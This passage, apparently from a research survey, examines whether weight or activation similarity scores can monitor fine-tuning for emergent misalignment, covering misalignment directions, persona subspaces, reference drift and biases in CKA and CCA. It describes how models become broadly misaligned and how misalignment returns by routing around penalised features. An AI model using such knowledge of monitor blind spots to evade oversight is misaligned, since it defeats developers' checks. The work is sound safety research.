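Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, and so are not specific to safety. That fits the two smallest models well, but in the other three the alignment directions boosted harm more clearly than accuracy. The accuracy figures are rough, because fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 7 to 11 points in those models and the published scores have two decimals. Still, a partial link with safety remains possible. Even with such a link, the energy measure would not distinguish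 the two tasks, because it was the same for both.

Harmful training might still share some other set of directions with safety training. To check this, the team used the Mode Subspace Overlap score from the previous section to compare the top directions of each pair of updates. If safety had its own region of weight space, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap most, since one builds safety and the other damages it. All pairs overlapped more than chance, but in the aligned models the useful and harmful updates overlapped most, and the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. In the safety-tuned models, the useful update overlapped most with the safety update, and far more than the harmful update did. A monitor that flagged high overlap with that safety subspace would therefore flag the maths training before the harmful training.

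This may be partly because the useful and harmful updates both start from the aligned model, while the alignment update starts from the base model. A shared starting point cannot explain the safety-tuned result, where the useful and harmful updates also share one but the useful one is closer to the safety update. However, the safety-tuned models were not very safe. Safety tuning lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official aligned version scores 1.74. A subspace from such a model may contain little of what makes the aligned version refuse.

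Ponkshe and colleagues also reversed the sign of the alignment update so that it would represent a loss of safety. The overlap is the same for either sign, so only the cosine could show whether harmful training pushes the weights back along the alignment directions.

Two further experiments support the negative result. The team repeated the weight tests on a Llama 3.2 1B model that had learned safety from pairs of better and worse answers, and saw the same pattern. They also trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removed the alignment directions from the update. This reduced both accuracy and harmfulness, and accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions. A developer who tried to isolate the harmful part of a mixed dataset this way would mostly be measuring what the model learned from the maths.

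### The same test on activations

Harmful prompts could still produce distinctive activations, even if harmful training doesn't change the weights in a distinctive way. Ponkshe and colleagues ran maths problems from MATH, harmful questions from BeaverTails and toxic statements from ToxiGen through the aligned models and through versions fine-tuned on the useful or mixed data. They recorded the activations at the last generated token. They reasoned that if harm had its own subspace, activations from the two harmful sets would consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the maths problems.

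The two harmful sets and the maths problems all overlapped with one another more than expected by chance in the later layers. In some cases, a harmful set overlapped more with the maths problems than with the other harmful set. Maths is an odd harmless comparison because it differs from the harmful prompts in many ways, but the result held in Qwen 2.5 1.5B when the team replaced the maths problems with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusal.

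Comparing the main directions of a checkpoint's activations with those that harmful prompts produce would not reliably warn of misaligned learning. Whether any activation reference can do better depends on how one extracts it.

### A direction that transfers between misaligned models

Anna Soligo, Ed Turner and colleagues (2025, Alignment Forum) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice until it gave misaligned answers to 18.8% of unrelated questions. At each layer, they averaged the model's activations over the tokens of misaligned answers and subtracted the average over the tokens of aligned answers to get a misalignment direction. When they added the direction to the activations of the original chat model at a middle layer, up to 50% of its answers were misaligned.

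The direction also transfers across datasets. Soligo and colleagues extracted one from a medical model with nine very small LoRA adapters and removed it from the activations of a model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, which had 336 larger adapters. Misalignment fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. This is good evidence that different harmful runs come to rely on something in common, which is necessary for a known misaligned model to serve as a reference. A monitor also needs harmless runs not to affect the direction, and this result does not show that.

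The result does not carry over easily to weights. The team also produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter can only add one fixed direction to the activations, by an amount that varies by token, so this direction can be read from its weights and compared with the misalignment direction at the same layer. The cosine similarity between them was only 0.04, although adding either one makes the model misaligned.

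In a space of 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.014, so a cosine of 0.04 is a little more than noise. Squaring 0.04 gives an overlap of 0.0016, about eight times the chance value of 0.0002. So an overlap can be many times the chance value and still be far too small to use as an alarm.

Soligo and colleagues offer two explanations. The adapter's direction may contain the relevant part of the misalignment direction along with a lot of noise. Consistent with this, removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's own output direction reduced misalignment by 30%, while removing it from all of that layer's activations reduced misalignment by 76%. The two directions may also have similar effects later in the network. When the team added each one separately, the resulting changes in later layers had a cosine of 0.42. This is a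 reason for a monitor to read activations some layers after the adapter rather than compare the adapter's weights with the misalignment direction.

### Persona subspaces

To extract that direction, one needs a misaligned model. Nadaf built a reference without one, from a Qwen2.5-14B chat model before any harmful fine-tuning. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers a question under a neutral instruction.
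2. It then processes the identical answer twice, once after an instruction that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as carefully cautious.
3. For each layer, one averages the activations over the answer in both passes and subtracts the cautious average from the reckless one.

The answer is worded the same in both passes, so the difference reflects what the model has been told about the speaker, although the instructions also differ. Twelve such pairs, read at 24 layers, give 288 difference vectors for each domain. The top four directions of these vectors form that domain's persona subspace.

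Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code. The four subspaces had a mean overlap of 0.513, against 0.00078 by chance, and the six pairs of domains ranged only from 0.479 to 0.545. Subspaces built in the same way for writing style, from contrasts such as formal and casual, overlapped more, at 0.801, and subspaces for topic overlapped at 0.455. The comparison with chance therefore makes the evidence for a shared persona look stronger than it is.

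The stronger evidence comes from interventions. Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations at three layers throughout a harmful fine-tune. This cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model's activations raised the rate steadily with the dose, up to 45.4%, while most answers stayed coherent.

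The success is harder to interpret because removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow bad advice that the fine-tuned model normally gave 90.2% of the time. The projection may therefore have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character of any kind. The random control also had the same rank as the persona subspace but wasn't matched for the share of the activations that subspace carries. In a model that had already become misaligned, removing the subspace while it generated answers cut misalignment by only 36%, so the subspace seems to matter more for acquiring misalignment than for expressing it afterwards.

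Applying the projection to the weight gradient, the weight changes that would reduce the training loss fastest, had no effect on misalignment, which was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it. The two experiments are not perfectly matched, because the activation runs trained seven types of weight matrix and the gradient runs only two. But the persona subspace also accounted for only 0.3% of the weight change in the published misaligned models that Nadaf examined, about as much as a random subspace of the same size. So searching the weights for a subspace that comes from the activations is unlikely to work.

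A reference for comparing weights must be built from weight updates. Nadaf built a reference subspace from the updates of three misaligned models and found that the changes from fine-tuning were about a hundred times more concentrated in it than in the copied persona subspace. Nobody has yet built an equivalent reference from benign updates, so this concentration may occur in fine-tuning generally.

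The case for an activation reference is stronger but has a similar gap. The average activation shifts of the three misaligned models pointed in nearly the same direction, with a sharing score of 0.90. Models with random adapters of matching size scored 0.11, well above the theoretical chance value of 0.014, so random adapters are a fairer baseline than theoretical chance. Matched benign runs would be fairer still, because random adapters have not learned to answer questions about medicine or money.

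### Do the findings conflict?

The studies' findings on weights are consistent. Ponkshe and colleagues found no safety-specific subspace in weight updates, and Nadaf found that blocking weight changes along the persona subspace did not help.

Their results on activations seem to contradict each other. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is not linearly separable, yet the other two studies produce and suppress misalignment with a few linear directions. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies extracted different things. Ponkshe and colleagues kept the directions along which each set of activations is largest. These reflect whatever dominates the activations, which may be topic, format or length. Since their formula does not subtract the mean, an average activation common to all prompts would also count as a main direction of every set. The other studies subtracted one condition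 from another, which cancels what the conditions share and keeps even a small difference.

A made-up layer with three neurons shows how both findings can hold. For both harmful and harmless prompts, the first two neurons vary widely with the topic, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The third is close to +1 for every harmful prompt and close to −1 for every harmless one. The first two neurons carry 99.5% of the energy in each set, so an energy threshold of 0.9 keeps only the plane they span in both sets, and the overlap is 1. But the third neuron alone separates the sets, and the difference between their means lies along it.

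The same can happen with weights. Suppose two updates each keep 100 directions out of 4,096. They share one direction that matters a great deal for safety, and the rest are random. The expected overlap is about 0.034, compared with 0.024 if all 100 were random, so the shared direction barely changes the average.

Real models behave much like the three-neuron layer. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained linear probes, which are classifiers that score a prompt by a weighted sum of its activations, to tell harmful from harmless requests. In eight aligned chat models the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on requests they had not seen. Harmful requests are thus linearly separable in activation space, even if the main subspaces of harmful and harmless prompts overlap. (A model can recognise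 a harmful request and still be misaligned, so this is not a test for misalignment.)

Ponkshe and colleagues say in an appendix that their results are compatible with steering a model along chosen directions. They reject the stronger claim that these directions form a stable subspace that encodes only safety and can be edited without affecting anything else. Nadaf's experiment supports them on this point, since the projection that prevented broad misalignment also eliminated performance on the narrow task.

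*Safety at One Shot* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that gradients from different refusal examples occupy nearly the same low-rank subspace, so a single example can stand in for a whole batch. But this doesn't show that the subspace is specific to safety. Gradients from ordinary helpful answers might occupy it too, and the useful updates in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments suggest this is a real possibility.

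Sparse autoencoder features may give a cleaner reference than raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a layer's activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) offers a proof that, under its assumptions, a safety subspace can be recovered from these features with arbitrarily small error, while recovery from the raw activations has an irreducible error. The error is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the projection matrices of the recovered and true subspaces. For subspaces of equal rank k, its square is 2k(1 − overlap), so the claim is equivalent to saying that the overlap with the true subspace can get arbitrarily close to 1 using the features but not using the raw activations.

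### Containment tests

Style subspaces overlapped more than persona subspaces in Nadaf's experiment because formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine as in code. The high score shows how little style depends on the domain, but does not indicate whether "persona" is merely a style. This is a general problem with raw overlap, since anything two subspaces have in common can make them overlap.

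Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, which compares how models represent five types of request they might refuse, such as requests for pirated material or help with scams. The subspaces for the five types overlapped heavily at first, and much of that overlap came from the decision to refuse or comply, which all the types share. After the team removed the two components that correlated best with this decision, the mean overlap was 0.667 in Llama 3 8B, 0.332 in Mistral 7B and 0.266 in Gemma 2 9B, with large differences between pairs of types.

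Even the corrected overlap predicted behaviour poorly. When Sharma and colleagues removed one type's subspace from the activations, the model's decisions about another type sometimes changed little despite a high overlap, and sometimes changed a lot despite a low one. Removing subspaces closer to the decision components tended to have larger effects.

A containment test asks a more specific question than raw overlap: how much of subspace A lies inside subspace B, where B represents a rival explanation? It is

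containment of A in B = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² / k_A,

where Q_A and Q_B are orthonormal bases and k_A is the rank of A. When both ranks are equal, this is the ordinary overlap, and only the choice of B makes it a different test. When they differ, the order matters. A plane inside a subspace of rank 50 has a containment of 1, but the larger subspace has a containment of only 0.04 in the plane. Mode Subspace Overlap is 1 either way.

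Nadaf combined the four domains' persona subspaces into one shared subspace of rank 8, and did the same for style and topic. Containment of the persona subspace was 0.182 in style and 0.097 in topic. Chance is about 0.0016, so persona and style are related, but both results are below the 0.30 limit Nadaf set in advance. The persona subspace shares the equivalent of about 1.5 of its eight directions with style (0.182 × 8).

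This is better evidence for a distinct persona than the 0.513, but it depends on the chosen rivals. A broader set of style contrasts might capture more of the persona subspace. Four domains allow only 70 ways to reassign the subspaces between persona and a rival, so a permutation test cannot give a p-value much below 0.014.

For a training-time monitor, ordinary learning is the most important alternative explanation for a high score. To test for it, one can build a reference subspace H from several harmful runs and a subspace B of the same rank from their matched benign controls, then compute the containment of H in B. If both have rank 4 and the containment is 0.75, a harmless run that changes the model exactly along B would score 0.75 against H. Removing B from H gives a more specific reference because it leaves only the part that ordinary learning does not use.

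The subtraction can also remove the direction that matters, if harmful and harmless training both move the model along it but by different amounts. Nghiem and colleagues' runs on extreme sports came close to this. It is safer to keep both versions of the reference and to record how far a checkpoint has moved along each, as well as the overlap.

### Whether a reference fixed before training stays valid

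A reference comes from one state of the model, which training then changes. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can weaken the link between harmful prompts and refusal. The activations may move away from the region that produces refusal, or the region itself may rotate. The projection onto a fixed refusal direction would fall in both cases. Extracting the direction again from the current checkpoint helps distinguish the cases, because the new direction matches the old one only if the region has not rotated.

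Such directions move even in ordinary training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) re-extracted the refusal direction at successive checkpoints while three models trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) on reasoning problems and general dialogue. The direction drifted throughout, most in the early stages. Differences like these are partly measurement error, because a direction extracted from a finite set of prompts changes a little when the prompts do. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), refusal directions from resampled prompts mostly had a cosine above 0.9 with each other, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in some early and middle layers of fine-tuned Qwen3-8B models. In those layers, a cosine of 0.75 between two checkpoints would not be evidence that the direction had moved.

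Reinforcement learning may move directions further. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained on maths by GRPO, which rewards a model for answers that beat the average of a group of its own attempts. The paper examined the direction separating prompts that call for reasoning from prompts that call for recalling a fact, a distinction unrelated to safety. After training, this direction had a mean cosine of only 0.453 with its counterpart before training, and 0.17 at the lowest layer. Yet a new probe on the trained model still separated the two types of prompt with an AUROC of 1.00.

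The information was therefore still present, but the best direction for reading it had changed. The old direction may still work, since training a new probe doesn't test it. When two groups are very far apart, many different directions separate them perfectly. Even within a single model, the directions found by Nabi's two methods had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.85. The right test is to apply the old direction to the new checkpoint.

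Cao and colleagues ran this test for harmfulness. They froze their probes and applied them to 138 versions of the eight chat models, all fine-tuned on harmless data such as general instructions, code and maths. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points. How well the probes worked depended on which token they read. At the last token of the user's request, every frozen probe worked about as well as before, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987, although the activations there had moved considerably. A similarity score would have registered that change even though the reference was still good.

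Chat models also receive a few formatting tokens after the request, which mark the start of the assistant's turn. At the last of these tokens, the distance between harmful and harmless requests on the probe's scale, relative to their spread, fell to a median of 38% of its original value in the models that had become more compliant and 87% in the others. At the original threshold, the probes now missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the more compliant models. They still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.981, so the misses were mainly due to the outdated threshold.

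A monitor described as reading "the last token of the prompt" could be reading either position, so its designers need to specify which. The less stable position, the final formatting token, is better for some purposes. Across all 138 models, the remaining distance at that token was smaller when compliance had risen more (a rank correlation of −0.87). In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the distance had already fallen to a median of 50% after 25 of 200 steps, when compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. The decline of a fixed reference at that token is therefore a useful signal of weaker refusal, though not of emergent misalignment. Some decline is normal, since a probe for the length of the request also lost accuracy there, even in models that still refused.

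A direction from the starting model can also remain useful for steering. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that refusal could be found at a different layer after a Llama 2 7B chat model was fine-tuned on medical data. Adding the starting model's refusal direction at the new layer reduced the success score of an automated jailbreak, GCG, from 31 to 4. A fixed direction may therefore need to be used at a different layer before it needs to be replaced.

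A reference can also become incomplete while staying accurate. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) selected 20 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B that made the original model misaligned when strengthened and made a misaligned model behave better when reversed. They then fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice with a penalty for moving these features in the harmful direction. After one epoch, misalignment was 40% without the penalty, 21% with a moderate penalty and 2.8% with a very strong one, though the very strong penalty also made 12% of the answers incoherent. Penalizing the same features also reduced misalignment when the bad advice concerned other subjects. With more epochs, however, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

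Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for why misalignment returned despite the penalty. The features might have changed their meaning, later layers might have learned to work around the penalty, or the model might have become misaligned through other features at or before layer 20. The first seems less likely because the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, although good reconstruction does not prove that each feature kept its function. Changes in later layers were not necessary, since misalignment also returned when the team froze those layers. Misalignment disappeared when they replaced the layer-20 activations with those of the original model as each token was generated, which points to other features at or before layer 20. A new search found features there that could steer the model towards misalignment, and penalising these along with the original 20 features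 kept misalignment lower.

This is the most serious warning against relying on a short, fixed list of features, but it comes from a model trained under a penalty on those features. The penalty pushes the model to learn the narrow task without using them. A monitor that only records the features creates no such pressure, so they may remain informative for longer. Developers create a weaker form of the pressure if they discard every run that sets off the alarm and keep adjusting the data or settings until one does not, because they are then selecting for runs in which the reference does not detect the harm.

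## Choosing the rank and the number of prompts

Even with a good reference, a similarity score can change when the model hasn't, because the score also depends on how many directions each subspace keeps and how many prompts the monitor runs.

### How the rank decides the score

Suppose the reference and the checkpoint have the same strongest direction, and all their other directions are unrelated. The overlap is 1.0 at rank 1 but about 0.1 at rank 10, because the subspaces then share only one of their ten directions.

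At much higher ranks the score climbs again, because large subspaces have no room to avoid each other. If the unrelated directions are random, the expected overlap in a layer of d neurons is

(1/k) × (1 + (k − 1)²/(d − 1)).

The 1 inside the brackets comes from the shared direction, and the fraction comes from accidental overlap among the rest. For 4,096 neurons this gives:

| Rank | Overlap with one shared direction | Overlap by chance |
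|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.0024 |
| 64 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| 2,048 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

An overlap of 0.10 means very little without the rank, because it is about 42 times chance at rank 10 but only 2% above chance at rank 400.

The risk of a low rank is that the monitor misses a shared direction. If the only shared direction is the fifth strongest in both models, the overlap is close to 0 up to rank 4 and rises to 0.2 at rank 5.

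The score is also unstable when the rank falls between two nearly equal singular values. Suppose the starting model's singular values are 10, 5.01 and 4.99, and the monitor keeps two directions. A tiny change in training can swap the second and third directions, which lowers the overlap with the starting model from 1 to 0.5, whereas at rank 1 or rank 3 the overlap would stay at 1. The best place to set the rank is therefore just before a large drop in the singular values.

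### The chance value

The chance values in the table follow from a short argument. Take a fixed subspace of rank k₁ and a random one of rank k₂ in d dimensions. If one projects each of the d coordinate axes onto the random subspace, the squared lengths of the projections always add up to k₂. A random subspace favours no axis, so the expected squared length is k₂/d for each axis, and likewise for any other unit vector. The fixed subspace has k₁ perpendicular unit vectors, which makes the expected value of ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² equal to k₁k₂/d. Dividing by the smaller rank leaves

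chance overlap = max(k₁, k₂)/d.

Two random rank-4 subspaces in 5,120 dimensions, the sizes used for Nadaf's persona subspaces, have an expected similarity score of 0.0008. If either subspace fills half the dimensions, the expected score is 0.5, even if the other has rank 4.

Random overlaps also stay very close to the chance value. For two random subspaces of rank 4 in 5,120 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.0003, so an overlap of 0.01 would be statistically significant by a wide margin but too small to matter in practice. Two sets of activations from the same model are never random relative to each other, because they pass through the same weights. Exceeding the chance value is therefore only a minimum check.

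### Energy thresholds

The rank can instead be set to the number of directions needed to capture a given share of the energy, as Mode Subspace Overlap does. The rank then adapts to each layer, but it can also change between checkpoints, and that alone can change the score.

For example, suppose the reference contains directions a and b, and a checkpoint has directions a, c and b with 91%, 5% and 4% of its energy. At a threshold of 90%, the monitor keeps only a, and the score is 1. At the next checkpoint, the directions are the same but their shares are 89%, 6% and 5%. The monitor now keeps a and c, so the score falls to 0.5, which might trigger an alarm even though a's share fell by only two percentage points.

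The score can also rise without the subspaces becoming more similar. If the reference keeps 100 of 4,096 directions and training spreads the checkpoint's energy so that its rank grows from 100 to 1,000, the score expected by chance rises from 0.024 to 0.244, and two unrelated subspaces would seem to be converging.

It is also unclear what share of the energy is enough. *Essential Subspace Merging for Multi-Task Learning* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied weight updates to combine several fine-tuned models into one. A few components held most of an update's energy and nearly reproduced the fine-tuned model's performance. But adding the weakest components from 19 other tasks substantially damaged performance on the target task, even when those components held as little as 0.1% of the energy. Components that seem negligible individually can therefore matter together.

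A component's singular value can also be a poor guide to its effect on the model. If one drops the i-th component of a weight update, the expected squared error in the layer's output is

σᵢ² × the average of (vᵢ · x)²,

where σᵢ is the singular value, vᵢ is the input direction and x is the layer's input. A component with σ = 1 whose input direction has an average square of 100 contributes 100. One with σ = 5 and an average square of 1 contributes 25, yet a cut based on singular values would keep the second and drop the first. Li and colleagues avoid this by running sample inputs through the update and finding the main directions of the resulting output changes. They don't subtract the mean, so a shift common to all inputs still counts. A monitor could do the same with its monitoring prompts, at a fixed rank.

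### Why CCA fails with few prompts

The number of prompts matters most for CCA. With n prompts, each column of an activation matrix has n entries, which sum to zero after centring, so the columns lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. With 115 prompts that is 114 dimensions, and the 4,096 columns of almost any activation matrix span all of them. U_X and U_Y then span the same space, and all 114 canonical correlations are 1, whatever the model has learned.

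No refinement of CCA can fix this while keeping its invariance to invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score with this invariance has the same defect once there are at least as many neurons as prompts. If two activation matrices both have rank n, where n is the number of prompts, some invertible map turns one into the other, so replacing one with the other can't change the score.

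The way a program averages the correlations can hide the failure. If it divides their sum by the number of neurons, the result is 114/4,096, or 0.028. This looks like almost complete dissimilarity, but two identical checkpoints would get the same score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports a similar pattern for independent random matrices. Mean CCA peaked where the number of neurons roughly equalled the number of samples and then fell as the matrices got wider, while PWCCA approached its maximum and stayed there.

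SVCCA did better in those tests because each matrix was first reduced to a small, fixed number of components, but this doesn't remove the problem entirely. The mean squared canonical correlation is a subspace overlap in prompt space, so with k components and n prompts its chance value is k/(n − 1). With 20 components and 115 prompts that is 0.18, and lowering it to 0.01 would take 2,001 prompts. If the usual 99% rule kept 60 components, the chance value with 115 prompts would be 0.53. The plain mean correlation, which SVCCA normally uses, has an even higher chance value.

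### The same danger in ordinary CKA

CKA is not invariant to invertible linear maps, so it still distinguishes between models when there are few prompts, but its values become badly inflated. To see why, let X and Y be unrelated matrices whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. We omit centring because it hardly changes the result.

In the similarity table XXᵀ, each of the n diagonal entries is a prompt's dot product with itself, the sum of p squares, which is about p. Each of the roughly n² other entries is the dot product of two unrelated prompts. These average 0, and their squares average p. The sum of all the squared entries is therefore about

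np² + n²p = np(p + n),

and the same holds for YYᵀ. CKA's numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The off-diagonal products cancel on average, but the diagonal ones are all about p² and add up to np². Dividing gives

CKA ≈ np² / (np(p + n)) = p/(p + n).

With 115 prompts and 4,096 neurons, two unrelated matrices score about 0.97. The entire score comes from the diagonal entries, which compare each prompt with itself.

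Random Gaussian data are close to the worst case. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA when one randomly shuffles the prompts of one matrix so that they no longer match:

chance CKA = √(PR_X × PR_Y)/(n − 1).

Here PR is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the squared singular values. It measures the effective number of directions in the data, from 1 if a single component has all the variance to r if r components have equal shares. The Gaussian matrices above have a ratio of about 111, which again gives a chance level of 0.97. If both activation matrices had a ratio of 5, the chance level would be only 0.04. The width of the layer doesn't determine the ratio, so a developer has to compute it.

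Inflation also compresses real changes. Gröger and colleagues proved that if two representations share part of their signal, CKA still approaches 1 as the layer gets wider and the number of prompts stays fixed. In their Gaussian example, let c be the CKA that unlimited prompts would give. Extending the calculation above, the measured value is about

(p + nc)/(p + n).

With 115 prompts and 4,096 neurons, measured CKA stays between 0.973 and 1 as c ranges from 0 to 1. A fall in measured CKA from 1 to 0.99, which most people would dismiss as noise, would mean that c had fallen from 1 to about 0.63.

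The measured value still rises whenever c does, so the bias distorts absolute values more than the order of checkpoints. If a monitor is used only to find the checkpoint that has moved furthest, ordinary CKA could be enough, as long as the participation ratio stays about the same during training. If the reference has a ratio of 10 and the checkpoint's ratio grows from 10 to 40, chance CKA doubles from 0.09 to 0.18, which can hide a real loss of similarity.

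### Debiased CKA

Since the inflation comes from the diagonal, the remedy is to leave the diagonal out. Let K and L be XXᵀ and YYᵀ with their diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a column of n ones, so that **1**ᵀK**1** is the sum of all the entries of K. The debiased estimate of the numerator is

H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀKL**1**)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

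and

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L)).

The first term compares the tables entry by entry, as before. The other two centre them without bringing the diagonal back. The formula needs at least four prompts and can give slightly negative values. Shi and colleagues show that if the prompts are randomly shuffled, the score has a mean of exactly 0 and a variance of 2/(n(n − 3)), provided that H(K, K) and H(L, L) are positive. With 115 prompts the standard deviation is about 0.012, so unrelated activations would score close to 0 instead of up to 0.97.

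In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested ordinary and debiased CKA on random matrices. They compared a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix with others that had 1,024 rows and from 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, from roughly 0.07 to 0.71 according to an approximation they quote. Debiased CKA stayed at zero throughout.

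They then compared two image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brain activity as they viewed the same images, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) for 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG) for 1,854. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong image. Shuffling barely changed ordinary CKA for fMRI and did not change it at all for MEG, so most of the apparent similarity did not depend on what people were seeing. Debiased CKA dropped to zero for shuffled and random data, and stayed positive only for correctly matched fMRI recordings. It also reproduced the known resemblance between early visual areas and a network's early layers, whereas ordinary CKA gave similar scores across many layers.

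The case for debiasing also applies to comparisons between checkpoints of one model, because the bias depends only on the shape and spectrum of the matrices. It applies even though brain recordings are much noisier than a language model's activations, and checkpoints are much more alike than a network and a brain.

### Calibrating by shuffling

Procrustes distance has no comparable correction, but shuffling gives a baseline for it. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the prompts of one matrix 200 times, compute the score each time, and sort these 200 scores together with the real one. The 191st of the 201 values becomes a threshold τ, which unrelated data exceed at most 5% of the time. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

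(s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

Reordering the prompts gives a baseline for any score that depends on matching prompts. It doesn't work for subspace overlap in neuron space, because the principal directions don't depend on prompt order. For that score, the baseline has to come from random subspaces or control runs.

If a monitor reads many layers and reports only the most extreme score, each value in the shuffled baseline must also be the most extreme score across those layers, with the same shuffle applied to every layer. In simulations with unrelated data, the highest CKA was larger for 128-layer models than for two-layer models because they had more pairs of layers to compare.

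Calibration can change a study's conclusions. Gröger and colleagues measured the correlation between language models' ability and their similarity to vision models. After calibration, it fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. They concluded that most of the apparent convergence was an artefact of model size. Shi and colleagues dispute this because the threshold rises with the participation ratio and can rise faster than the real similarity. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85.

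The same reversal could happen between two checkpoints. Suppose an earlier checkpoint has a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.10, and a later one has a CKA of 0.65 with a threshold of 0.40. The later checkpoint looks more similar to the reference before calibration but less similar afterward (0.42 against 0.56). Debiased CKA largely avoids this problem because its chance value is zero for every layer and checkpoint.

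Both methods set the zero point at "no relationship", which is the wrong comparison for an alarm because checkpoints of one model are practically always related. The zero point makes scores easier to interpret, but developers can only learn how far harmless training lowers the score by measuring benign runs.

### Centred kernel distance and sampling error

Removing the bias does not remove the random error from having used one set of prompts rather than another. In November 2026, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, gave error bounds for a close relative of CKA. While CKA depends on the angle between two similarity tables, centred kernel distance (CKD) is the straight-line distance between them:

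CKD² = ‖XXᵀ/p − YYᵀ/p‖² / n²,

with X and Y centred. This simple version is biased as well, but unlike CKA, the squared distance has an unbiased estimator, which skips every term that pairs a prompt or a neuron with itself. The variance of that estimator is at most

C × (CKD² × ε + ε²), where ε = 1/n + 1/p_X + 1/p_Y

and p_X and p_Y are the numbers of neurons sampled from the two networks. The constant C depends on how extreme the activations get. The complexity of the inputs doesn't enter the rate, so varied text does not in principle require exponentially more prompts than simple text. The bound also tightens as the two representations get closer, which suits checkpoints that have only begun to drift.

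Xiong and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists in their setting. They imagine a network in which a share q of the neurons respond one way and the rest another. Its true CKA with a certain reference is q/√(2q² − 2q + 1). The average of any estimate from a finite sample of neurons is a polynomial in q, and no polynomial equals that expression over a range of q. The same argument rules out an unbiased estimate of the squared Procrustes distance, which is 2 − 2√q in this example.

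The proof assumes that the experimenter sees a random sample of neurons, as when electrodes record part of a brain. A monitor usually reads every neuron in its layer, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. Debiased CKA is still not perfectly unbiased when every neuron is read, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. If a monitor stores only some of the neurons to save space, the sampling problem does apply. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that the usual corrections to CKA ignore this problem, and they propose an estimator that corrects for sampling both inputs and neurons.

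The CKD estimator also needs to change if the same neurons are read at every checkpoint. The standard estimator treats the neurons of the two networks as separate random samples, so it would typically be negative for two identical checkpoints. With fixed neurons, H from the previous section can be used for all three terms, giving H(K, K) + H(L, L) − 2H(K, L), with each table divided by p. This version corrects for the choice of prompts and is exactly zero when the checkpoints are identical.

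Xiong and colleagues advise keeping the number of inputs close to the number of neurons, because increasing only one eventually stops helping. With 115 prompts and 4,096 neurons, ε is 0.0092, and the prompts account for 95% of it. Doubling the number of prompts would nearly halve ε, while doubling the number of neurons would reduce it by less than 3%. For a monitor of this size, any extra computation should go toward more prompts. The advice comes from tests on CKD in random networks, image networks and monkey visual cortex. CKA's error was much less regular in the same tests, so the advice is only a rough guide for CKA.

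CKD is sensitive to the overall size of the activations, so it changes when all activations grow by the same factor, whereas CKA does not. This makes CKD useful alongside CKA in a monitor, although Xiong and colleagues do not present it as a better measure.

More prompts of the same kind can't make up for a narrow choice of prompts. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a collection the size of ImageNet, which has over a million. But when they compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets, the CKA values and the ranking of model pairs changed with the dataset. Pairs with moderate similarity varied most. A score from 4,000 coding prompts may therefore be precise and still be a poor guide to what the model does with medical questions.

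### A procedure for setting up the score

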